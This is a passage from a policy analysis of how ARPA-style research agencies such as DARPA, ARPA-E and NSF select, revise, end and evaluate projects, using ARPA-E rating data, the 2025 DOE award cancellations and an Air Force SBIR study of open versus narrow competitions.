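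Such studies may understate what reviewers know, because they cover only projects that won funding. The NIH funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 applications in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, and most of the winners had very good scores. Comparing the winners with one another doesn't show how much worse the poorly scored applications would have done. The ARPA-E study has the same problem to a lesser degree, because ARPA-E funded proposals across the whole range of scores.

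Critics of peer review mainly complain that it penalizes novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* by randomly assigning reviewers to medical grant proposals, and found that more novel proposals received lower scores. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, summarize the research as showing that peer review delivers good average quality but fewer new approaches that might prove very valuable. That trade may suit an agency that wants reliable results from every project, but probably not one that needs a single team out of ten to succeed spectacularly.

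An agency can also keep peer review and change how it uses the scores. Carson and colleagues showed scientists who had won NIH grants four real project abstracts at a time, each with 30 made-up review scores, and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The scientists accepted a slightly lower average score when reviewers disagreed more, and those closest to a project's field were the most willing to do so. When the researchers cut the budget in a separate experiment, participants first dropped the projects that reviewers disagreed about.

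Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' preferences to several sets of review scores. On average, this changed about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent when they used the preferences of the scientists closest to the field. ARPA-E's program directors departed from the ranking far more, although the two studies measure slightly different things. The scientists' choices were hypothetical, and nobody has tracked whether the contested projects would have done better.

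Franzoni and Stephan propose that reviewers consider a project's possible outcomes and judge separately how likely and how valuable each one is. The reviewer who gave the new method a 1 might say that it has a 10 percent chance of working but would be very valuable if it did, a difference that a single score hides. The scheme doesn't work when nobody can estimate the chances, which Franzoni and Stephan call ambiguity. This would be true of many proposals in a young field such as AI safety, and an agency then has little choice but to rely on someone's judgment.

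### Favoritism and personal taste

DARPA's selection rules guard against favoritism mainly by barring financial conflicts (DARPA, 2024). A professor on loan from Stanford may not review Stanford's proposals, and a manager may not review proposals from a spouse's employer. Another manager takes over the conflicted proposal, and the office director decides on it before hearing the original manager's advice on the other proposals. The two managers may not discuss the conflicted proposal during the review.

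Officials who helped select a contractor for an award of more than $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for a year. Much research falls below this threshold. The largest of the 165 ARPA-E projects received $6.7 million.

Written reasons are the main protection against subtler favoritism, and DARPA has not always kept them. *Improvements Needed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2013), an audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General, examined 36 DARPA contracts worth about $426 million and found departures from the review or contracting rules in 35. Many of these concerned the type of contract, but in 28 cases staff had not adequately documented why they chose the proposal. The auditors did not identify any contract that DARPA should not have awarded, but without written reasons it would be hard for them to distinguish a risky choice made on merit from favoritism.

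Rejected applicants can't check how managers chose among proposals. DARPA will discuss the strengths and weaknesses of their own proposal, but its staff aren't allowed to tell them how many proposals came in, how many won or who the reviewers were. Confidentiality protects the other applicants' ideas. An agency could still publish the number of proposals and the share that managers funded against the reviewers' advice without exposing anyone's work.

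Conflict-of-interest rules don't cover a program manager's intellectual preferences. Some of the ARPA-E program directors in Goldstein and Kearney's interviews mixed safe and risky projects, while others consistently preferred risky ones. If the manager of the program on planted flaws believed that the solution must come from studying the model's internals, teams with other methods might have no chance. ARPA-E encourages its program directors to fund several approaches, which reduces this problem, but one person still decides which approaches qualify.

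A preference for novelty can also mislead a manager. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of James Allison, who spent years studying how to release the immune system's brakes so that it could attack cancer. By the mid-2000s, related treatments had disappointed and drug companies had lost interest, so continuing with the same idea was the risky choice. Allison continued, regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2018. A manager looking only for new directions might have passed over his work.

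### Staff who leave their discretion unused

NSF gave its staff a similar freedom on a small scale from 1990 to 2006, when program officers could award Small Grants for Exploratory Research without outside review. They could spend up to 5 percent of a program's annual budget on these grants, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. Wagner and Alexander's *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013) reports that a 2001 review found the grants took up about 0.6 percent of NSF's operating budget. Over 16 years, NSF made 4,972 awards totaling $284 million.

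In the early 1990s, one grantee wanted to read DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane, an idea that had not yet appeared in the refereed literature. The grant helped start a new approach to rapid DNA sequencing. Wagner and Alexander judged that more than 10 percent of the grants had transformative results, compared with the 3 percent that a National Academies report had suggested for high-risk research. They took the high success rate as a sign that staff were still too cautious and mostly backed projects that were likely to work. Their figures relied partly on the grantees' own accounts, and they had no comparison group, so the 10 percent may be too high.

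The Good Science Project, which argues for changes in how governments fund science, blames NSF's culture for program officers' reluctance to make these grants. It says they think peer review makes a grant respectable, and that even mild doubt from a colleague can deter them. Program officers were also reluctant to use EAGER, the successor to these grants, and in 2021 NSF made fewer EAGER awards than in any year since it fully introduced them in 2010.

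NSF staff may have had less damning reasons for using so little of the money. The 5 percent was a ceiling they had no duty to reach. Exploratory grants came out of each program's ordinary budget, so every one left less for proposals that reviewers had endorsed. Many staff also believed that peer review already allowed enough risk. ARPA-E's program directors, by contrast, served short terms, had no long career at the agency to protect, and worked among colleagues who expected them to take chances. An agency that copies only the legal power to overrule reviewers should expect its staff to use that power as sparingly as NSF's did.

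NSF has since given its program officers more freedom, for a different reason. It had lost many staff and had a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. Its staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), cuts the minimum number of reviews from three to two and allows officers to recommend an award without a panel discussion. The memo also urges officers to decline low-scoring proposals without discussion and ends panelists' right to ask for one. Officers may therefore use their new discretion to follow the scores more closely, and a proposal that one reviewer loves and two dislike could be declined without discussion.

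## How projects and programs are changed or ended

After a mission agency chooses a team, it can still change the team's targets, extend the work, cut the budget or stop paying. People tend to call any end to the work a cancellation, whatever the reason. Suppose the imaginary program on planted flaws loses a team. The agency may have ended the project because the team missed a milestone in its test, or the program may have reached the end of its three years. The agency may have dropped the program because model makers had begun to publish tamper-proof training records, so fewer buyers needed a detector. Or a new government may have withdrawn the money.

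Anyone judging the agency needs to know why each project ended. A missed milestone is evidence about the team's approach in a way that a political cancellation is not. Counting all endings together hides how often the agency's projects fail and how strictly it manages them.

### Changing a project's milestones

At ARPA-E, each team agrees on milestones with the program director before work starts. Every quarter, the director rates the project green, yellow or red on technical progress, cost, schedule, overall performance and, since 2015, progress toward the market. Green means the project is meeting its milestones, yellow means it has missed some but can recover, and red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies, the overall rating was green in 55 percent of project quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent over roughly the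 agency's first six years.

When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower it, move the date or drop it. If the team is meeting its milestones too easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45 percent of ARPA-E projects had a milestone changed, and 17 percent had changes in a quarter or more of their reporting periods. The true share is probably higher, because the agency's database recorded a change only when staff added or deleted a milestone, and they sometimes rewrote the target instead. On average, ARPA-E added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule.

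These revisions make the ratings hard to interpret. A project can go from red to green because the team solved its problem or because the director replaced the target it had missed. In the imaginary program, a test that caught 60 percent of flawed models would be rated red under the original 80 percent milestone and green under a lowered one, although buyers would still need the same protection. The National Academies could not determine whether milestone changes caused the ratings to change. They wrote that finding out would require a comparison group and a record of exactly why ARPA-E changed each milestone.

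### How often ARPA-E ends projects

Mission agencies have a reputation for cutting projects ruthlessly. Physics Today says ARPA-E managers can quickly end projects that fail to progress. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* says strict milestones allow "rapid reprioritization of Agency funds towards only the most promising technologies."

The National Academies found that ARPA-E had ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or just under 6 percent. The total is uncertain because the same chapter counts only 234 projects finished by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those 234, the share would be about 11 percent.

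ARPA-E usually let projects continue even when they were in serious trouble. About 39 percent of the 440 projects, or roughly 170, had at least one red quarter. All but three of the projects it ended were red in their last quarter, so it ended only about one in eight of those that ever turned red.

These figures cover only ARPA-E's early years, and DARPA may have been harsher, particularly under Tether. Teams may also work faster or accept a change of direction because their project could be ended, and a count of endings would not show this. But ARPA-E's program directors revised projects far more often than they stopped them.

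### The prospects of a red project

The National Academies also reported how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project has a 66 percent chance of being red again next quarter and about a 46 percent chance of being red the quarter after that. The second figure is the sum of three possibilities. The project can stay red throughout (0.66 × 0.66, or 43.6 percent), improve to yellow and return to red (0.29 × 0.08, or 2.3 percent), or improve to green and return to red (0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent). In that second quarter, it has a 41 percent chance of being yellow and a 13 percent chance of being green.

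If ARPA-E had ended every project after two red quarters in a row, it would have ended 66 of every 100 projects that had just turned red. According to the table, about 22 of those 66 would otherwise have improved one quarter later.

The alternative is to keep paying all 66 teams for another quarter. The average award of $2.3 million, spread over three years, is about $190,000 a quarter, so waiting would cost about $13 million, or $570,000 for each project that improved. That is about 25% of the cost of a new project. Waiting looks worthwhile if an improved project is likely to produce something valuable, but a better rating does not guarantee that, especially when the director may have lowered the target.

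The table also overstates the chance of recovery, because it has no column for projects that ended. A project that ARPA-E stopped while it was red had no rating the next quarter, so it dropped out of the calculation. If the 440 projects averaged ten quarters each, there were about 308 red quarters, 22 of them just before an early ending. Counting those 22 as failures to recover would lower the chance of improvement from 34 percent to about 32 percent.

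That correction is small. A larger problem is that the estimate treats a project in its second red quarter like one that has just turned red. A team that has already spent three months failing to fix a problem probably has worse prospects, so the true number of recoveries among the 66 may be well below 22. ARPA-E could resolve this by publishing what happened to projects after one, two and three consecutive red quarters. The National Academies say only that some projects recovered after several red quarters and went on to full term.

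They also argue against a fixed two-quarter rule because a project can fall behind for reasons unrelated to its technology, such as a lead researcher's short illness. A rule that lets managers make exceptions would deal with that. The argument for having some rule is that managers may be slow to admit that a project they chose has failed. If this were common at ARPA-E, new program directors would probably end more of the projects they inherited. About 70 percent of projects changed directors at least once, and the National Academies found no link between a change of director and an early ending. This is modest evidence against the worry, since only 25 projects ended early and a real difference would be hard to detect.

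### Whether active management works

A manager who can stop, shrink or extend a project has what economists call real options, meaning the right but not the obligation to act after learning more. These options are worth most when the outcome is very uncertain. An agency can afford to start a project with a one in ten chance of success if it can stop after spending a third of the budget.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff exercised these options. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budgets or timelines staff cut were less likely to produce early results, such as papers or patents, than uncut projects of about the same final size.

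Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their findings fit that view, since staff seem to have taken money from the weaker projects. However, a cut can itself damage a project, for example by forcing a team to lay off a researcher mid-experiment, so some projects may have been weaker because they were cut. To separate these explanations, an agency would have to cut some struggling projects at random and leave similar ones alone, which few program managers would agree to.

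If directors mostly react to bad news by rescuing or trimming weak projects, they may miss chances to put more money into strong ones. In a program that needs one spectacular success, doubling the best team's budget could matter more than ending the worst project three months earlier.

### Programs that end on schedule

ARPA-E's programs last about three years, and most then end without anyone having to prove that they failed. A program director who wants to continue has to make the case for a new program. Ending programs on schedule frees money for new ideas, but good projects then need another funder. After a 2010 ARPA-E program on capturing carbon from power plants, the Department of Energy's fossil energy office took up 3 of its 15 projects. DARPA's larger budget lets its offices pursue one military challenge through successive programs, sometimes for decades.

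One early AI program at DARPA ended on schedule even though it had met its target. Speech Understanding Research began in 1971 and cost about $3 million a year. A study group led by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had set the demanding goal of building, within five years, a computer system that could understand continuous speech from several cooperative speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of their sentences.

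In 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system did so. It knew 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 percent of the sentences, while the systems from two other teams misunderstood more than half. But Harpy could handle only sentences that followed a restricted grammar on one narrow subject, and took far longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. The researchers hoped for another five years of funding, but DARPA, then under Heilmeier, declined and did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until the mid-1980s.

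DARPA's dispute with the researchers was over renewal. Some popular accounts say that DARPA canceled the program in 1974 because it felt misled about what the researchers would deliver, but the final tests took place in 1976. The case shows that a program can pass its final tests and still disappoint its sponsor. The goal specified vocabulary, speakers and errors in detail but allowed an artificial grammar, which pilots and commanders could not be expected to use.

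The decision scattered a research community that had taken five years to build, but the community's ideas survived. Harpy's beam search, which saved time by following only the most promising interpretations of a sentence at each step, became standard in speech recognition and machine translation. Meanwhile, IBM continued to develop the statistical methods that later dominated the field. Progress therefore did not depend entirely on DARPA's money, and it is hard to say how much the funding gap delayed it.

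### Strategic Computing and a change of direction

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983 with Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion over a decade. In its plan, DARPA promised three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It scheduled advances in computer vision, speech, reasoning and hardware so that each would be ready when it was needed for the demonstrations.

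The vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at walking pace in 1985 and went faster in later tests, but driving across open country proved much harder. Progress in reasoning was also slower than the plan assumed. The plan relied heavily on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These programs tended to fail in situations their rules did not cover.

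In 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office. He doubted that expert systems would lead to general machine intelligence and wanted DARPA to fund technologies whose progress was already speeding up. He cut AI funding sharply and favored parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. DARPA ended the vehicle project soon afterward, and by the early 1990s high-performance computing had largely replaced machine intelligence as the program's aim.

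The cuts coincided with the collapse of the commercial market for expert systems and the specialized computers that ran them, a period often called an AI winter. DARPA's withdrawal made the downturn worse for university groups, but companies were losing confidence for their own reasons, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

Speech recognition fared better. DARPA began testing competing teams on the same recordings and comparing their error rates, which made progress easy to see. In the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx recognized about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on. The contrast suggests that a research area with a shared, credible test is easier to defend when an agency's priorities change, but it does not show that the areas DARPA cut were less valuable.

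According to Azoulay and colleagues, the two researchers who gained access to DARPA's archives, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, used it to write a history of Strategic Computing. Without such access, outsiders struggle to tell whether a program's problem has changed or its new manager prefers something else. Both may have been true of Strategic Computing, since hardware was advancing quickly and Schwartz had strong views about AI. When ARIA canceled funding calls in its Safeguarded AI program, it cited the rapid progress of leading AI models. A reader of such an explanation would want to see what evidence had changed and when.

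### Political delays and budget cuts

Governments can also stop research whose technical prospects have not changed. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018), an audit by Congress's watchdog, describes an early case at ARPA-E. In 2017, the new Trump administration delayed 68 ARPA-E awards while it reviewed whether the Department of Energy's planned funding matched its own priorities. Nearly all of the agency's funding passed the review between May and September, but the ten recipients GAO interviewed described late starts and trouble keeping or hiring staff. GAO separately found that the administration had improperly withheld $91 million that ARPA-E had not yet assigned to any award.

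In 2025, the second Trump administration proposed to cut ARPA-E from $460 million to $200 million for fiscal 2026, which the Department of Energy called "a fiscally responsible level." The budget for running the agency would have stayed at $40 million, so money for projects would have fallen by 62 percent, from $420 million to $160 million. Congress instead provided $350 million in a law signed in January 2026. In April, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $300 million for 2027, again more than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

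Cuts of this kind mostly reduce the number of new programs. The National Academies reported in 2017 that ARPA-E set aside the full cost of each project from a single year's budget because it feared the next year's budget might be zero. DARPA, whose budget was safer, paid for its projects year by year. ARPA-E's practice protects existing projects if a later budget is small, but it leaves the agency with little money for plans that run longer than a few years. It offers less protection if the government withdraws money it has already committed.

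### The 2025 cancellations

On October 2, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that it was ending 321 awards from six offices, including ARPA-E (*Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, 2025). It said that individual reviews had found the projects economically unviable or of too little use to the nation's energy needs.

Few of the awards seem to have come from ARPA-E. Latitude Media reported that a longer list of 647 awards began to circulate five days later and that the department did not confirm it. The Business Download counted five ARPA-E projects on that list, worth $46.26 million of its nearly $24 billion total. Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) attributed 308 awards to the longer list and 340 to the announced one. By April 2026, the department had decided to keep or modify 268 of the 308, but only 16 of the 340. The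 awards it kept or modified included some from ARPA-E.

The number of cancellations can overstate or understate how much work was disrupted. According to EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations* (2025), 165 of the 321 awards were due to end in 2025 anyway, and five projects accounted for nearly half the money. Projects could also stall without being officially ended. About six months after the announcement, Latitude Media reported that the department had formally withdrawn the funds of just 30 projects, while many others waited for decisions or payments. The cement maker Sublime Systems laid off two-thirds of its workers while waiting for news of its $87 million grant.

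In a July 2026 court filing, the administration contradicted its official reasons, acknowledging that it had canceled $7.6 billion in grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state," according to ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026). All 16 states had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Anyone who took the October announcement at face value would have mistaken these projects for technical or commercial failures.

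Courts have restored some of the money. In January 2026, a judge ordered the department to reinstate seven awards worth nearly $28 million, and in June a judge overturned the cancellation of 11 projects worth $82.1 million, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Judge overturns DOE's cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*. Most recipients have a harder route because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* explains, challenges to the ending of a particular award generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but cannot reinstate a grant. A small company may run out of money before the court rules.

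Congress responded in the 2026 budget law by requiring the department to notify the appropriations committees at least three business days before it ends an award of more than $1 million. ARPA-E's average award was $2.3 million, so the rule would cover many of its terminations. The EFI Foundation (2026) reports that the law also bars the department from ending awards on the grounds that they no longer serve program goals or agency priorities.

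That ban would not obviously prevent ARPA-E from ending a project that missed an agreed milestone. But it could make it harder for a program director to end sound work that industry has overtaken, because the director's reason would be that the project no longer serves the program's goals. A mission agency under such a law would need to write the conditions for a change of direction into its agreements at the start, especially for AI safety work, where the problem may change within a year. For example, if the agreement said that a project would end once a commercial product passed the test set for the project, the director could point to the test result, and a court could check it.

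## What evaluations show about the portfolios

The record of a single project can show why it ended, but a government deciding whether to keep, enlarge or copy a mission agency needs an evaluation of its portfolio, which is everything the agency has funded. Few people have managed to produce one.

### Why a portfolio is hard to judge

Most of the value of high-risk research comes from a few projects. Azoulay and colleagues point out that one success can justify many failures. They add that nobody can measure, accurately and soon enough for politicians to act on the result, how often an agency finds a one-in-a-thousand idea.

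Even when great successes are more frequent, it is hard to judge an agency by counting them. Suppose 1 project in 100 becomes a great success, and an agency has completed 165 projects, as many as Goldstein and Kearney studied at ARPA-E. The chance that none of them is a great success is 0.99^165, or about 19 percent. An agency with twice that success rate still has about a 4 percent chance of having none.

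If an evaluator compared the two agencies by counting their great successes, the better agency would average 3.3 and the worse one 1.65, but the better one would lead only about 70 percent of the time. They would tie 14 percent of the time, and the worse agency would lead 16 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the evaluator would need about 2,300 completed projects from each agency. ARPA-E had completed only 234 by the end of 2015.

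The evaluator would also have to recognize a great success when it happened. The ARPANET carried its first message in 1969, and most people did not hear of the internet until the 1990s. An evaluator judging the project after ten years would have seen a network for researchers. Evaluators therefore count things that happen sooner and more often, such as papers, patents and private investment, and hope these correlate with later success.

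Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency. If 30 of 100 funded start-ups attract investors, and 25 of them would have done so anyway, the agency caused only five of the deals. An evaluator has to estimate that 25 from a comparison group of similar start-ups that got no money. Choosing that group is the hardest part of most evaluations, because a good agency picks start-ups that were likely to do well anyway.

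### What evaluators found at ARPA-E

The National Academies published an assessment of ARPA-E in 2017. When the assessment began, the agency had been running for six years. Since projects last about three years, the committee had only about three years' worth of finished work to examine. The committee concentrated on how ARPA-E operated and whether it was funding promising technologies that others had neglected.

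One of the committee's case studies covers SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program on devices that control and convert electricity. Manufacturers make nearly all of these devices from silicon, which wastes more power at high voltages than some newer materials. ARPA-E paid 14 teams to work on alternatives, with a target price below 10 cents per ampere for a 1,200-volt device. The committee liked the mix of teams and expected several strong prototypes, but it noticed that almost none of the big manufacturers had joined. After a three-year project, a technology like this needs another two to five years of steady funding before a factory can make it, and most of the companies involved were too small to pay for that. The committee could judge whether the idea was sound but not whether anyone would use it.

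The ARPA-E case studies are weak evidence about the whole portfolio. The National Academies committee deliberately chose programs with the potential for broad impact and warned that its cases were not representative. Each funded team also reviewed and approved the account of its own work. The committee's main conclusions concern ARPA-E's methods. It found that the agency tolerates failure and gives its staff freedom, both of which research on innovation links with good results. It also wrote that only time would provide evidence of the agency's long-term performance.

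Two academic studies compared ARPA-E's results with those of others. Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) examined nearly 4,000 awards that the Department of Energy had made since 2009 and found that ARPA-E's awards were more likely than those from the department's other offices to lead to both a paper and a patent. Some of this difference arises because ARPA-E was set up to fund work that combines science with invention, while the other offices mostly specialize in one or the other.

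Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010. These firms later patented more than rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government program, and other clean-energy start-ups. They also did better than the rejected applicants on business measures such as venture capital raised and survival, but no better than the other clean-energy start-ups. ARPA-E may have helped its start-ups invent without helping them sell, or it may have picked inventive firms in a difficult market. With 25 firms, the study could also have missed a real business advantage.

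The National Academies' 2026 evaluation recommended performance measures that reward risk taking, which suggests that the agency still has no settled way of judging its own portfolio after 17 years of funding.

### How often DARPA's results reach users

DARPA is old enough for its successes to have become visible, but its records are poor. The fullest attempt to count the successes is the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), which DARPA paid for. It lists 124 unclassified products that passed from DARPA to the military over 40 years, or about three a year. Around 50 date from the 1990s. The institute thought the list missed many earlier successes, because program managers leave, companies forget to credit DARPA and the agency keeps few historical records.

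Because a list of successes can't show a success rate, the institute also traced all 18 programs it identified as new in fiscal 1991. Twelve of them, or 67 percent, led to a transition, meaning that someone took up the results for use or further development. Studies of commercial product development suggested a rate of 18 to 25 percent for projects at a similar stage, and the institute called DARPA's performance impressive.

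That comparison favors DARPA. A commercial product succeeds when customers buy it, while the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies counted a DARPA product as a success once the military had adopted it into a major development program, even if it never reached a soldier. Half of the 18 programs were consortia with industry or existed to put a technology into military equipment. Without them, the rate falls to 56 percent. The products from 1991 also had less impact than the average for the decade, so DARPA may have taken fewer risks that year. With only 18 programs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 87 percent.

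Ranka, the former program manager, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of DARPA programs meet their goals and reach users. Much of the gap between that figure and 67 percent probably comes from different definitions of success. An agency can look good by counting every handover to another laboratory, or look daring by counting only what the military uses.

In 2015, GAO could not report a reliable transition rate for the 150 programs DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. GAO instead studied a random sample of ten programs and identified four factors that helped transition. The two most important were demand from military or commercial users and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest, both of which were usually apparent when the program started. The other two, collaboration with likely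 users and success in meeting clear technical goals, came later.

GAO recommended that DARPA review transition plans at its milestone meetings, train managers more and publish more technical data. The Defense Department declined to act, saying that DARPA's director already discussed transition with managers and that tailored training suited their short terms. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA's worry was reasonable, since managers judged on transition have an incentive to choose safe projects that a customer already wants. But it could have recorded outcomes consistently without setting targets for them.

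Other parts of the Defense Department have similar gaps. In 2013, GAO reviewed programs created to move technology to military users. The vast majority of their projects passed to a user, although about a quarter went to organizations such as test centers for more development. Most of the programs did not track what happened to the technology afterward.

The 2015 audit appears to be GAO's most recent attempt to measure DARPA's results across its portfolio. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) examines whether the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA has the powers it needs to manage research across the armed forces.

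ARPA-H and ARIA are too young to judge by their results. The first assessment of ARPA-E began when the agency was six years old, which was still early, and ARPA-H will not reach that age until 2028, nor ARIA until 2029. IARPA is old enough, but its budget is secret, so outsiders cannot compare what it achieved with what it spent.

### The argument from famous successes

Supporters of the ARPA model often reply that DARPA gave the world the internet and GPS. The strongest version of this argument is about the size of the payoff. DARPA's budget in recent decades has been roughly $3.5 billion a year at 2021 prices. If it had spent that much every year since 1958, the total would be about $240 billion, or about 1 percent of US economic output in 2021. If DARPA's work on the internet raised output by 1 percent for a single year, it repaid everything the agency has spent, including on projects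 that failed.

That depends on how much credit DARPA deserves. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory each worked out packet switching, the method the internet uses to send data in small blocks, before the ARPANET existed. Computer networks would therefore probably have come without DARPA. They might have come later, or as separate commercial networks that could not exchange data, since DARPA also paid for the open rules that let different networks connect.

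DARPA's claim to GPS is weaker. It helped pay for Transit, an earlier satellite navigation system that the Navy took over, but the Air Force led the development of GPS from 1973. DARPA listed GPS among its achievements in a report it commissioned for its fiftieth anniversary.

Even if DARPA deserves much of the credit for technologies such as the internet, that would not show that the ARPA model works elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that DARPA had received by far the most attention of the agencies with the ARPA name, and that ARPA-E had no comparable success. People who cite the internet as evidence for the model rarely mention HSARPA, the version that the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2002. Judging the model by DARPA alone biases the assessment toward success.

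The famous cases also provide little guidance on how to run an agency. Cheney and Van Atta note that many studies of DARPA draw conclusions from one part of the agency or one period. The ARPANET and stealth aircraft came from periods with opposite management styles. The successes are good evidence that a government can earn back its money by funding risky research for decades, but they don't show whether managers should set strict milestones, overrule reviewers or choose the problem themselves.

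### Narrow topics against open ones

The strongest evidence on choosing the problem comes from a US Air Force program. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025) studies the Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that pays small firms for research.

The Air Force traditionally ran narrow competitions that described the product it wanted in detail, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on its aircraft. In May 2018 it began holding open competitions as well. A firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need, but had to show that someone in the Air Force was interested in buying it. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, and a narrow award paid about $150,000 for nine months. Winners of either kind could apply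 for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million.

Both kinds of competition used the same selection process. Officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out. Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just below the cutoff. These firms usually had nearly the same score, so any large difference in their later outcomes probably came from the award.

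Howell and colleagues applied it to 2,283 firms that competed between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They followed the firms until January 2023. The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome.

| Outcome after the competition | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning a narrow award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR, worth over $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
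| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 points | +7.0 points |
| At least two SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

Open awards helped firms on the first four measures, although they paid a third as much as narrow awards. Narrow awards had no clear benefit except making firms more likely to win further SBIR money. The Defense Department dislikes this pattern because some small companies depend on SBIR awards and never sell anything to the military or anyone else.

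Howell and colleagues favor the explanation that firms knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. An open award let a firm adapt a product it was already developing for civilian customers, and interest from a large military buyer then helped it raise money.

### Whether the firms or the topics made the difference

Open competitions attracted different firms than narrow ones did. About 10 percent of applicants to the open competitions had already raised venture capital, compared with 2 percent in the narrow ones, and more of them came from places such as Silicon Valley. If those firms simply made better use of any award, the Air Force could have recruited them without changing its topics.

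Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology barely changed the results. Among 507 firms that had entered a narrow competition before an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points and of a wide-ranging patent by 11 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and uncertain, so the kind of firm probably matters more for that outcome.

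Howell and colleagues also ran a test on only the narrow competitions, including older ones going back to 2003. They measured how specific each topic was by how much its proposals differed from one another. Winning on a topic in the least specific third raised the chance of a later patent by 7.4 points more than winning on a more specific topic, or 5.8 points more with all the adjustments. But the fully adjusted estimates for specific topics were negative, so the gain mostly offset a loss. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that winning on a broader topic raised the chance of a patent compared with no award.

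The main weakness of the study by Howell and colleagues is that it compares 328 narrow topics with only six open ones, all from 2018 and 2019. They estimate that open awards beat narrow ones by 20 points on military contracts, with a margin of error from 1 to 39 points. Some results for subgroups are hard to believe. Among firms with more than about five employees, winning a narrow award seems to have cut the chance of a later military contract by 31 points, although only 27 percent of these firms got one at all. The finding that open awards did better holds up across many checks, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. In one check, on 21,365 proposals, the gap on military contracts was 9.4 points.

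Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that its reform succeeded. That job also made the study possible, because the Air Force never publishes the names of losing applicants or anyone's scores.

The study avoids the problem of rare successes by measuring common ones. The defense company Anduril won an open award in 2019, its first US government contract according to Howell and colleagues, and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. The main analysis counts a firm like Anduril the same as one with a single $60,000 contract. Howell and colleagues found similar results when they used dollar amounts. But an agency hoping to find one Anduril among a thousand firms still can't learn from this study which approach is more likely to succeed.

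### Whether a mission agency should name the problem

The Air Force results don't imply that a mission agency should stop naming problems. The Air Force's narrow topics specified a product, whereas a DARPA-style program usually specifies a result and lets the teams choose how to reach it.

The imaginary program on planted flaws shows the difference. Under a narrow topic, teams could propose only software that scans a model's internal values and reports the chance of tampering. Under an ARPA-style program, they could propose any test meant to pass the program's final exam, including one that examines models from the outside. Under an open call, they could propose anything that makes it safer to use a model somebody else built, such as tamper-proof training records. A plan for those records would not qualify for the ARPA-style program, which would fund only tests.

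The evidence closest to the ARPA model comes from the Department of Energy's SBIR awards. Their topics usually cover a whole area, such as solar hardware and software, and Howell found in 2017 that winning these awards had strong positive effects on firms. Howell and colleagues think the contrast with the Air Force's narrow competitions may be due to the energy program's broader topics and its having more first-time winners. The two departments have different customers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an agency can name a problem without doing harm if it leaves enough room for different answers.

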